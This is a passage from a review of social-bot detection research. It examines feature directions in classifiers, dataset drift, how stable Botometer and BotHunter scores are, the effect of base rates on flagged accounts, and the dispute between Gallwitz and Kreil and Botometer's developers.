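### Which studies report direction

Elmas and colleagues complain that many studies don't analyse the features and rely on the classifier to determine which ones matter. They write that as long as the classifier performs well, nobody considers the direction in which a feature was predictive.

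This is too strong as a description of the whole field. Besides Yang and colleagues, Shevtsov and colleagues published a SHAP plot for their election classifier, in which appearing on few Twitter lists, giving few likes and adding friends quickly pushed accounts towards "bot". Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues did the same for TwiBot-20 in *Why a bot is undetectable?* In their plot, many friends and many links, hashtags and mentions per tweet pushed accounts towards "bot", while the verified badge and emoticons pushed them towards "human".

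In all three plots, having many friends or adding them rapidly makes an account look more bot-like. Katyal's corpus is therefore the exception, and the agreement is some evidence that the direction is fairly stable. The evidence is weaker than three independent findings would be, because many of Shevtsov and colleagues' labels depended on Botometer, which had been trained on all five of M196's datasets. Their classifier may have learned the direction from Botometer.

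None of these studies compares feature directions between datasets. Yang and colleagues plotted one model trained on a mixture of five datasets, and they warn that the interpretation depends on the training data. Shevtsov and colleagues also trained models on older public datasets. These models reached an AUC of only about 0.61 on the election accounts, compared with 0.98 for a model trained on those accounts. They plotted only the election model, so readers can't tell whether some features reversed direction or stopped being predictive.

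Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2023) nearly had the necessary material in *BotArtist*. They trained their detector separately on each of nine datasets, then once on all nine together, and its average F1 fell from 83 to 69.

| Dataset | F1, trained on that dataset alone | F1, trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-stock-2018 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| TwiBot-20 | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| cresci-2015 | 98.3 | 82.7 |
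| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| gilani-2017 | 76.1 | 39.9 |
| feedback-2019 | 68.4 | 16.6 |

Pooling the datasets cancels out a feature that indicates bots in some and humans in others, which would produce losses like these. Differences in dataset size would also produce them, because TwiBot-22 contributes a million accounts and feedback-2019 only 518. SHAP plots for the nine separate models would help distinguish these explanations. The team put its plots for the final model in an online code repository, and the paper has no comparison of feature signs.

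Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues came closest to checking directly whether features reverse direction between datasets. They took the two features with the highest impurity importance in the caverlee data and drew the straight line that best separated bots from humans on those two. The line worked on caverlee but failed on varol-icwsm. The paper doesn't establish whether it failed because a feature had reversed, because the right threshold had moved, or because neither feature mattered in the second dataset.

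Their lists of the most informative features for the bots in cresci-2017 don't give the direction of each feature either. Average follower count ranks second for traditional spambots and third for fake followers, but a reader can't tell whether both kinds of bot have unusually many followers, both have unusually few, or one has many and the other few.

Anyone with the public datasets could easily fill this gap. Yang and colleagues trained a forest on each of 11 datasets using the same 20 features, so a SHAP plot for each forest would give 220 directions, one per feature per dataset. An even simpler check, which requires no model, is to compute the AUC of a single feature on each dataset. For example, tweet frequency could have an AUC of 0.9 in one dataset and 0.1 in another, which would mean that heavy tweeting indicates a bot in the first and a human in the second.

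### How search terms shaped the Polish results

Matyjaszek examines direction most carefully, in a study of Polish Reddit that classifies single comments rather than accounts, using 140 features and eight learning algorithms. The sign of a feature's average SHAP value was a poor guide to its direction. For the number of Polish words in a comment, the average was positive in the logistic regression models, although more Polish words pushed a comment towards "human". Many bots in the data wrote only English, and their zeros for this feature pulled the average up. Matyjaszek instead fitted a line to each feature's SHAP values against its feature values and used the slope to determine direction.

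Each algorithm was trained twice, once on 80% of the comments up to December 2024 and once on all of them. In all 16 models, the same 45 features had a consistent direction, 30 pointing to "bot" and 15 to "human". Importance was much less consistent, since the models' top-30 lists together contained 87 different features. For the clearest features, direction therefore seems more stable than importance. But the models were trained on nearly the same comments, so these results don't show whether direction would stay the same in a different dataset.

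The way Matyjaszek gathered the comments influenced some of these directions. The study started with about 10 million comments and kept those that contained phrases such as "I'm a bot", "by a bot" or "beep boop", or whose author had "bot" in the username. The resulting 40,791 comments came from 411 bot accounts and 1,007 people. Many of the bots identify themselves as bots in their names or comments. The filter caught the people by accident, for instance because they accused somebody of being a bot or had a username containing "Bottle".

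Among the 45 features on which all the models agreed, having "robot" in the username was the strongest sign of a human. Having another word that starts with "b" but isn't "bot" was also a strong sign. Both make sense in this dataset because a search for "bot" also collects people with such names. Few Reddit users in general have "robot" in their name, and the study gives no evidence that those who do are especially likely to be human.

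Digits in the username also pointed to "human", probably because the Polish bots tended to be named after their function. The checklist in the Arabic study, however, counted long handles of jumbled letters and numbers as a sign of a bot. On Twitter, a rule that treats digits as a sign of a human would probably classify as human some accounts with the kind of handle that labellers there distrust.

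Other directions look less accidental. Carets, which Reddit turns into superscript, were a sign of a bot, and so were username words repeated in the comment, as when an account called "videobot" writes about a video. Both fit bots that sign their comments with a standard footer. These directions should hold for other Reddit bots that openly identify themselves, but probably not for bots that try to pass as people.

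### What a sign inside a model means

A SHAP value describes how a classifier arrived at a score. Shevtsov and colleagues go further and infer from their plot that bots tend to ignore the like button, and they suggest that liking posts may be complicated to program. But their bot labels came from Botometer, Bot Sentinel and Twitter's suspensions, so even if the plot describes the classifier accurately, the pattern may reflect how those tools label accounts, or how people suspended by Twitter behave.

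Showing a feature's direction also doesn't ensure that a rule classifies every account correctly. Lopez-Joya and colleagues' forest wrongly flagged 165 of 543 people in TwiBot-20 as bots and missed 50 of 640 bots. One person it flagged was a journalist and activist who used many mentions and hashtags. Another had posted only three tweets, so their average number of links per tweet was unreliable and led the forest to misclassify them. One bot it missed covered sports events in plain text without links.

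A feature can even push accounts in different directions within one model. In M196, a low number of likes generally pushed an account towards "bot", but the effect was weaker if the account was gaining followers quickly. Lopez-Joya and colleagues found that high follower counts clearly pointed to "human", while low counts pushed some accounts towards "human" and others towards "bot".

On the pooled Italian and English datasets, the two-level tree gives a heavy tweeter a score of 0.9 in Italian and 0.1 in English, and the average score is 0.5. Knowing only the language, or only that the account tweets heavily, leaves the expected score at 0.5, so SHAP splits the 0.4 difference between each account's score and the average equally between the two features. Heavy tweeting gets +0.2 for the Italian account and −0.2 for the English one. On a summary plot, the red dots would form two clusters, one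 on each side of zero, and a line fitted through the points, as in the Polish study, would have a slope of zero.

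## Changes in accounts, platforms and the share of bots after training

A classifier's rules stay the same until someone retrains it, but the accounts it classifies keep changing. Operators rewrite their bots, platforms withdraw profile fields, and the share of bots rises or falls. Researchers can correct for some of these changes with simple arithmetic, but others make the classifier useless.

### Three kinds of drift

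Let $x$ be an account's features and $y$ its label, assumed here to be correct. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of features and label. It can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

$P(x)$ is how common each sort of profile is, and $P(y\mid x)$, which the classifier tries to learn, is the chance that an account with a given profile is a bot. $P(y)$ is the share of bots, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how common each sort of profile is among bots and among people.

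Dataset drift is any difference between the joint distribution of features $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data and their joint distribution among the accounts the classifier is later used on. If $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same, the features have drifted (covariate shift). If $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, the share of bots has drifted. If $P(y\mid x)$ changes while the share of bots stays the same, the relationship between features and labels has drifted (concept drift).

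Suppose a classifier has learned one rule, that heavy tweeters are bots. The table shows how the rule performs on 1,000 accounts in four invented situations.

| Situation | Bots | Heavy tweeters | Bots among heavy tweeters | Bots among light tweeters | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 200 | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| An election draws in more heavy tweeters of both kinds | 350 | 400 | 80% | 5% | 89% |
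| The platform removes most bots, and the rest behave as before | 40 | 80 | 40% | 0.9% | 94% |
| Operators slow their bots down | 200 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 77% |

The election changes the features, but the rule is still the best available. A real classifier could lose more than three points, because its training data might contain few accounts like the newcomers.

When the platform removes most of the bots, the classifier's accuracy rises, but 60% of the accounts it flags now belong to people. Labelling every account as human would be more accurate, at 96%. This is easy to correct if someone knows the new share of bots, because Bayes' theorem converts the old probabilities into new ones without new labels.

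When operators make their bots tweet less often, heavy tweeting no longer indicates whether an account is a bot. The old data would not show this change, and retraining requires newly labelled accounts.

Cresci and colleagues use "model drift" more broadly in their reply to critics, to mean any difference between training and use in the features a model relies on. The difference can arise because bots have changed or because the training data contained collection artefacts, such as the word "earthquake".

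### Bots that outgrew older detectors

The first social bots were easy to spot. In First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, Cresci says that bot makers put little effort into them at first, but changed tactics once researchers had detection methods and platforms had rules against malicious automation. Andrew Chadwick, a political communication researcher, adds that operators must find new ways to automate accounts each time Twitter changes its procedures.

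The standard example is the social spambots in cresci-2017, which the crowdworkers had mostly mistaken for people. Cresci's group tested an early version of Botometer on these newer bots, and according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser it had trouble detecting them. Having few followers had been a sign of a spambot until operators supplied their bots with followers.

It's harder to show that bots in general evolved in this way. The newer bots in cresci-2017 came from different places than the older ones, and the researchers found them by a different method, so an older detector might have missed them even if both kinds had existed all along. A fair measurement would need bots collected in the same way over many years.

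Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used two public lists of Reddit accounts that users had rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot", and kept the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes. They sorted these bots into 18 types by their timing, communities, language and topics. Most of the types had appeared by 2016, none has died out, and their proportions have hardly changed.

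The number of active bots did change, peaking during the Covid-19 pandemic and starting to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for data access. This is close to a pure change in $P(y)$, in which bots become rarer but look much the same. However, Sun and colleagues note that their lists mostly contain helpful, long-lived bots, since deceptive ones tend to disappear before they collect ten votes. Helpful bots have no reason to disguise themselves, so their stability is weak evidence that the bots detectors were built to find are also stable.

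### Accounts that use language models

Language models could make features based on an account's text less reliable. Ferrara (2023, *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*) argues that detectors which look for repetitive or limited language will struggle with fluent text. He cites research in which even expert annotators had difficulty telling the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, from human writing. The paper is a review and reports no new measurements.

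The measurements so far suggest that classifiers trained on older accounts do poorly on newer ones. In the earlier cross-dataset tests, a random forest trained on older datasets had a macro-F1 of only 23 out of 100 on Fox-2023, whose bots use language models. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that their detectors' average F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.452 as simulated language-model accounts adapted to them, and that detectors retrained on the newer accounts did better.

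Reported scores are much higher for detectors built for these accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, the repetitiveness of its sequence of tweets, retweets and replies (measured by compressing the sequence), and the output of two tools that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Its accuracy was 98.46% on one dataset and 97.50% on another.

Collection artefacts weaken these scores, as they do in older benchmarks. One of the two datasets, Fox-2023, takes its human accounts from varol-icwsm, gilani-2017, midterm-2018 and the Botometer feedback accounts, so these people had all joined Twitter by 2019, while the bots could have joined as late as 2023. Account creation date is one of the profile features, so a classifier could separate many of the bots from the people by date alone. The other dataset records accounts interacting in a simulated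 environment. Neither score is strong evidence of how the detector would perform on a live platform.

### Changes that the platform makes

A platform can cause drift without any change in the bots. Yang and colleagues wanted their data-selection classifier to use a profile field called geo_enabled, which recorded whether a user had switched on location tagging. The field had helped the classifier, but they removed it after Twitter stopped supplying it in May 2019. If they had kept using a classifier trained on the field, every account downloaded after that date would have had the same missing value, and every tree that split on the field would have sent all those accounts down one branch.

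The verified badge is still a field in Twitter's account data, but its meaning has changed. Twitter used to give the badge to accounts whose owners it had checked, so a classifier could reasonably treat it as a sign of a human. After Elon Musk took over the company in late 2022, Twitter began to sell the badge as part of a subscription, and in April 2023 it removed most of the badges it had previously given out. This affects any classifier that uses the badge, including Yang and colleagues' own, because bot operators can now buy it and journalists who won't pay have lost it. None of the studies discussed here measured whether the badge now suggests a human or a bot.

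Twitter also restricted access to its data. Since 2006, it had offered researchers application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software can download posts and profiles. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of these APIs in research on misinformation, crisis response and political behaviour. WIRED's *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023) reported that Twitter planned to end free access on 13 February 2023 and charge at least $100 a month.

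Musk defended the $100 monthly API fee as a way to remove bots, since the API lets software post automatically. The fee may have changed which bots remain. It may have affected openly declared bots most, because the hobbyists behind the art bots on botwiki.org are probably less willing to pay it than someone who sells followers by the thousand.

NPR (2023) reported that Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours, and her team planned to focus on Telegram, TikTok and Reddit as well as Twitter during the 2024 US presidential election. A classifier trained on Twitter profiles can't be used on the other platforms without changes, because their profiles have different fields.

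### Refreshing the training data

Updating the old datasets is now expensive, but even before the fee, new datasets were out of date when they appeared. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a dataset are probably a few years older than its publication date, and that many new detectors still train at least partly on obsolete data. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 51 papers from 2015 to 2024 that introduced detection algorithms, and found that many of the training datasets came from X, concerned political events and were mostly in English.

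Training on more labelled accounts doesn't always improve a detector. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* reports that the performance of most supervised detectors went up and down as they were trained on larger portions of the labelled data. The researchers attribute this to a difference between the added accounts and the test accounts, although random variation between training runs could produce a similar pattern.

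Botometer scored accounts from live data, fetching each account's 200 most recent tweets and the latest tweets that mentioned it. With its successor, Botometer X, users can retrieve scores from an archive or calculate new ones from data they supply, according to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. An archived score describes an account as it was when Botometer calculated the score. If someone has since hijacked, sold or automated the account, the score won't reflect the change.

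### Botometer's scores from one day to the next

Even while Botometer had live data, an account's score could change from day to day. The tool examined an account's latest 200 tweets, so an account that posted 50 times a day replaced the whole set in four days.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured the effect by requesting scores from the third version of Botometer for the same accounts every day at midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019. They obtained 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts. The accounts included 502 members of the US Congress, 516 members of the German parliament, 928 openly declared bots that mostly tweeted in English, and 27 German-language bots. The rest came from varol-icwsm, part of Botometer's training data.

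The table shows the share of each group that scored both above and below a cut-off at least once during the three months. The first cut-off is a score of 0.76, which a well-known study of German elections used. The second is 0.25 on Botometer's "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' theorem and assumes that 15% of accounts are bots.

| Accounts | Crossed 0.76 on the ordinary score | Crossed 0.25 on the automation probability |
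|---|---|---|
| Openly declared bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| varol-icwsm bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| varol-icwsm humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

About 11% of all the accounts crossed the 0.76 threshold. A study that used scores from a single day would therefore have classified some accounts differently if run a week later. This figure slightly exaggerates the problem, because an account counts as having crossed after one unusual day in 92. An account close to the threshold will also cross it often without its score changing much.

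Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also compared Botometer's performance in English and German. Its AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing the declared bots from US politicians and 0.77 for distinguishing the same bots from German politicians. Some of Botometer's features analyse English text and are meaningless for other languages, so its team offers a separate score that leaves them out. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used that score here, so the gap isn't simply a result of applying English features to German tweets.

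Another explanation is that the US politicians were unusually easy to classify. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave 47% of members of Congress a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suggest that Botometer's developers might have added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, an AUC of 0.93 overstates how well Botometer did on politicians it hadn't seen, and the German figure may be more typical.

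The fall from 47% to 0.4% in a year also shows how much a new version of a tool can change the results, since the politicians were human both times. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for researchers, warns that scores from different versions are usually not comparable.

### How many posts a stable score needs

Scores from BotHunter, a random-forest tool from Carnegie Mellon University, can also be unstable. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021), in *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, collected the tweets of 5,000 accounts over 150 days and recalculated each account's score as its tweets accumulated. The scores changed most over the first 20 tweets and levelled off at about 400. The team recommended at least 20 to 50 tweets per account and a cut-off of 0.70.

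*Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm* (Ng, 2022), a later summary of this work, reports that a reasonably consistent score needs at least 40 tweets or 20 days of data. A consistent verdict of bot or human needs only 20 tweets or 10 days, because a score can change without crossing the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.75, about 13% of accounts changed from bot to human or the reverse. This is close to the 11% in the Botometer data, although the tools and accounts were different.

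Ng suggests that accounts whose classification changes repeatedly may be cyborgs. That is plausible, but only one of the 5,000 accounts (0.02%) reached the maximum of 19 changes.

A classifier can give an account the same verdict every time and still be wrong. At the recommended cut-off of 0.70, BotHunter classed almost half of the 5,000 accounts as bots on the first day. The accounts had no independent labels, so the study can't show how many of those verdicts were correct. Collecting 400 tweets from a busy human activist would give a very steady score, but that score would be consistently too high if the classifier had learned that busy accounts are bots.

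### When bots are rare

Even if a classifier's scores are perfectly stable, the accounts it flags are less likely to be bots as bots become rarer. Suppose it catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. The table shows the results for 10,000 accounts.

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
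| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 47.5% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 5.9% |

The classifier and its balanced accuracy, 0.925, are the same in every row. Most benchmark datasets resemble the top row, because researchers prefer similar numbers of bots and humans. Nobody outside the company knows which row describes Twitter. Hays and colleagues note that Twitter put the share of bots among its monetizable users below 5%, while Musk, who was trying to buy the company, claimed that it was much higher. If Twitter was right, about half of the accounts this classifier labels as bots would be human.

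Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their own accounts so that 15% were bots, then applied Botometer with a cut-off of 0.76. Of the accounts it flagged, 59% were bots, and it missed 80% of all the bots. When they used only the German politicians and the declared bots, just 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. These figures imply that Botometer flagged only about 2.5% of the humans in the first case and 5.6% in the second. Humans still made up a large share of the flagged accounts because they outnumbered bots by almost six to one and Botometer caught few of the bots.

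Members of the Botometer team suggested that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found only one who might have done so, because her Facebook posts were automatically shared on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted during the period.

The automation probability is meant to account for bots being rare, but it is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of a raw score of 0.96 with an automation probability of 90%, which means that 10% of accounts with at least that score are human. The tutorial calls this a false-positive rate of 10%, but the false-positive rate is the share of humans that the tool flags. The 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human. In the 5% row of the table, 51% of flagged accounts are human, although the false-positive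 rate is 5%.

### Estimating the share of bots

The last column of the table shows why the share of flagged accounts should not be reported as the share of bots. The classifier flags 5.9% of accounts when 1% are bots and 5% when none are.

Gallwitz and Kreil regard estimating the share of bots by counting the accounts a classifier flags as circular. Choosing a cut-off for flagging accounts requires an assumption about how common bots are, and changing the cut-off changes that assumption, so the resulting count depends on it. In their example, 52% of the followers of seven German political parties were flagged as bots at a cut-off of 0.76, and 67% at 0.5.

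The circle isn't quite closed. If $q$ is the share of accounts flagged, $r$ the share of bots the classifier catches and $f$ the share of people it wrongly flags, the share of bots $p$ follows from

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the 5% row, this gives $(0.0925-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=0.05$, the correct share, without a guess about $p$. But $r$ and $f$ have to be right for the accounts being studied. If the true false-positive rate there were 8% instead of 5%, the same 9.25% flagged share would imply that only 1.5% were bots. Drift changes these two rates, so a researcher can't take them from a benchmark. Gallwitz and Kreil are therefore right that researchers who only counted flagged accounts didn't know how many bots there were, but the calculation is possible in principle, contrary to their claim.

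### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study that had found that bots made up 7.1% of the parties' followers before the 2017 German election campaign and 9.9% during it. In May 2019 they found 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and Botometer scored 270,572 of them above the original study's cut-off. They sorted these accounts by score and examined every 2,500th one, 109 in total, looking at timing, the apps used to post, and conversations with other users.

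They also obtained the list of bots from a study of vaccine-critical tweets, the only such list that other researchers shared with them. They sampled every 1,500th account on it, 132 in total, of which 11 no longer existed. They describe two further studies in which other researchers checked Botometer's classifications by hand.

| Accounts | Scored | Flagged by Botometer | Flagged accounts checked | Automated |
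|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 521,991 | 270,572 (52%) | 109 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 5,124,906 | 197,971 (3.9%) | 121 | 5 |
| Users who tweeted about masks | 500 | 29 (5.8%) | 29 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about Covid-19 vaccines | 675 | 68 (10%) | 68 | 1 |

The people Botometer flagged in the vaccine study included a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. Two others had retweeted a post that mentioned vaccinations and appealed for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The five automated accounts included a Dutch job feed and a bot that retweeted posts about green energy. None of them spread anti-vaccine claims.

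The results in the last three rows are expected from the arithmetic. If a tool wrongly flags 4 to 10% of people in a population with hardly any bots, almost all the accounts it flags will belong to people. Botometer could have produced these results even with a respectable AUC.

The first row shows a different problem, because Botometer flagged half of the followers although the sample contained no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. Gallwitz and Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet always got a score near the maximum. Many followers of a party read but rarely post, and such people were probably scarce in Botometer's training data. This drift in the features is so severe that no adjustment for the share of bots could repair the result.

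Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that the best guess for the number of bots among the followers is zero. A random sample of 109 flagged accounts would have contained no bots about one time in twenty even if 2.7% of the flagged accounts had been bots. That would be some 7,300 accounts, far fewer than the 83,000 implied by the original study. The 11 accounts missing from the vaccine sample matter too, because Twitter may have removed some of them for being bots. If all 11 were bots, the sample would have had 16 bots out of 132, or 12%, instead of 4%.

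### The reply from Botometer's developers

Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, report an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version in cross-validation, but write that accuracy may fall on accounts in new contexts, in other languages or with new behaviour. They also say that Botometer sometimes performs poorly on inactive accounts, and its website began to warn users about this. In their view, these limits affect every supervised classifier, and the remedy is regular retraining.

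Cresci and colleagues, who by then included two of Botometer's developers, accuse some critics of picking small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no bot detector is valid. They name Gallwitz and Kreil and object to the pair's tests on public figures' accounts, because social-media teams often run these accounts and they therefore don't represent ordinary users.

This is a fair criticism of the tests on members of Congress, Nobel laureates and journalists, but it doesn't apply to the party followers or the vaccine accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled those accounts at fixed intervals from lists that Botometer had produced, and most of the people on the lists were neither famous nor professional users of Twitter.

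Cresci and colleagues have a stronger objection to the labelling. Botometer's developers count any account that software partly controls as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts human even if apps posted for them, and published no labelling rules. Among the party followers, they describe a local party branch that reposted from Facebook and Instagram, a user who shared Instagram links, and six people whose phone games had tweeted for them. Counting all eight as bots would raise the share of bots among the 109 flagged accounts from 0 to 7%, but the other 101 would still have no reported automation.

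The two sides give similar advice on using scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that researchers label a substantial random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged accounts, and report how well the tool agrees with the labels. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking a subset by hand, publishing the rules for doing so, and repeating the analysis at several cut-offs. A random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts would also give the values of $r$ and $f$ needed in the formula for the share of bots, as long as people can recognise the bots.

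Botometer's developers suggest comparing whole distributions of scores instead of counting accounts above a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this. After they resampled their datasets so that each had 15% bots, the distributions still differed between datasets, and so did those of the different groups of humans. A higher average score in one political camp could mean that it has more bots, or only that its members tweet in a way that Botometer scores higher.

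Cresci and colleagues also suggest confirming a verdict with a second detector, but the results of doing so are discouraging. In one comparison, researchers applied Botometer, Tweetbotornot and a rule that looks for "heavy automation" to 122,884 accounts that had taken part in political debates in five Western democracies. All three methods found bots in every debate, but their estimates of how many differed widely. Agreement wouldn't have confirmed the estimates either, since two detectors that have both learned to treat inactivity as a sign of a bot will flag the same silent party followers.
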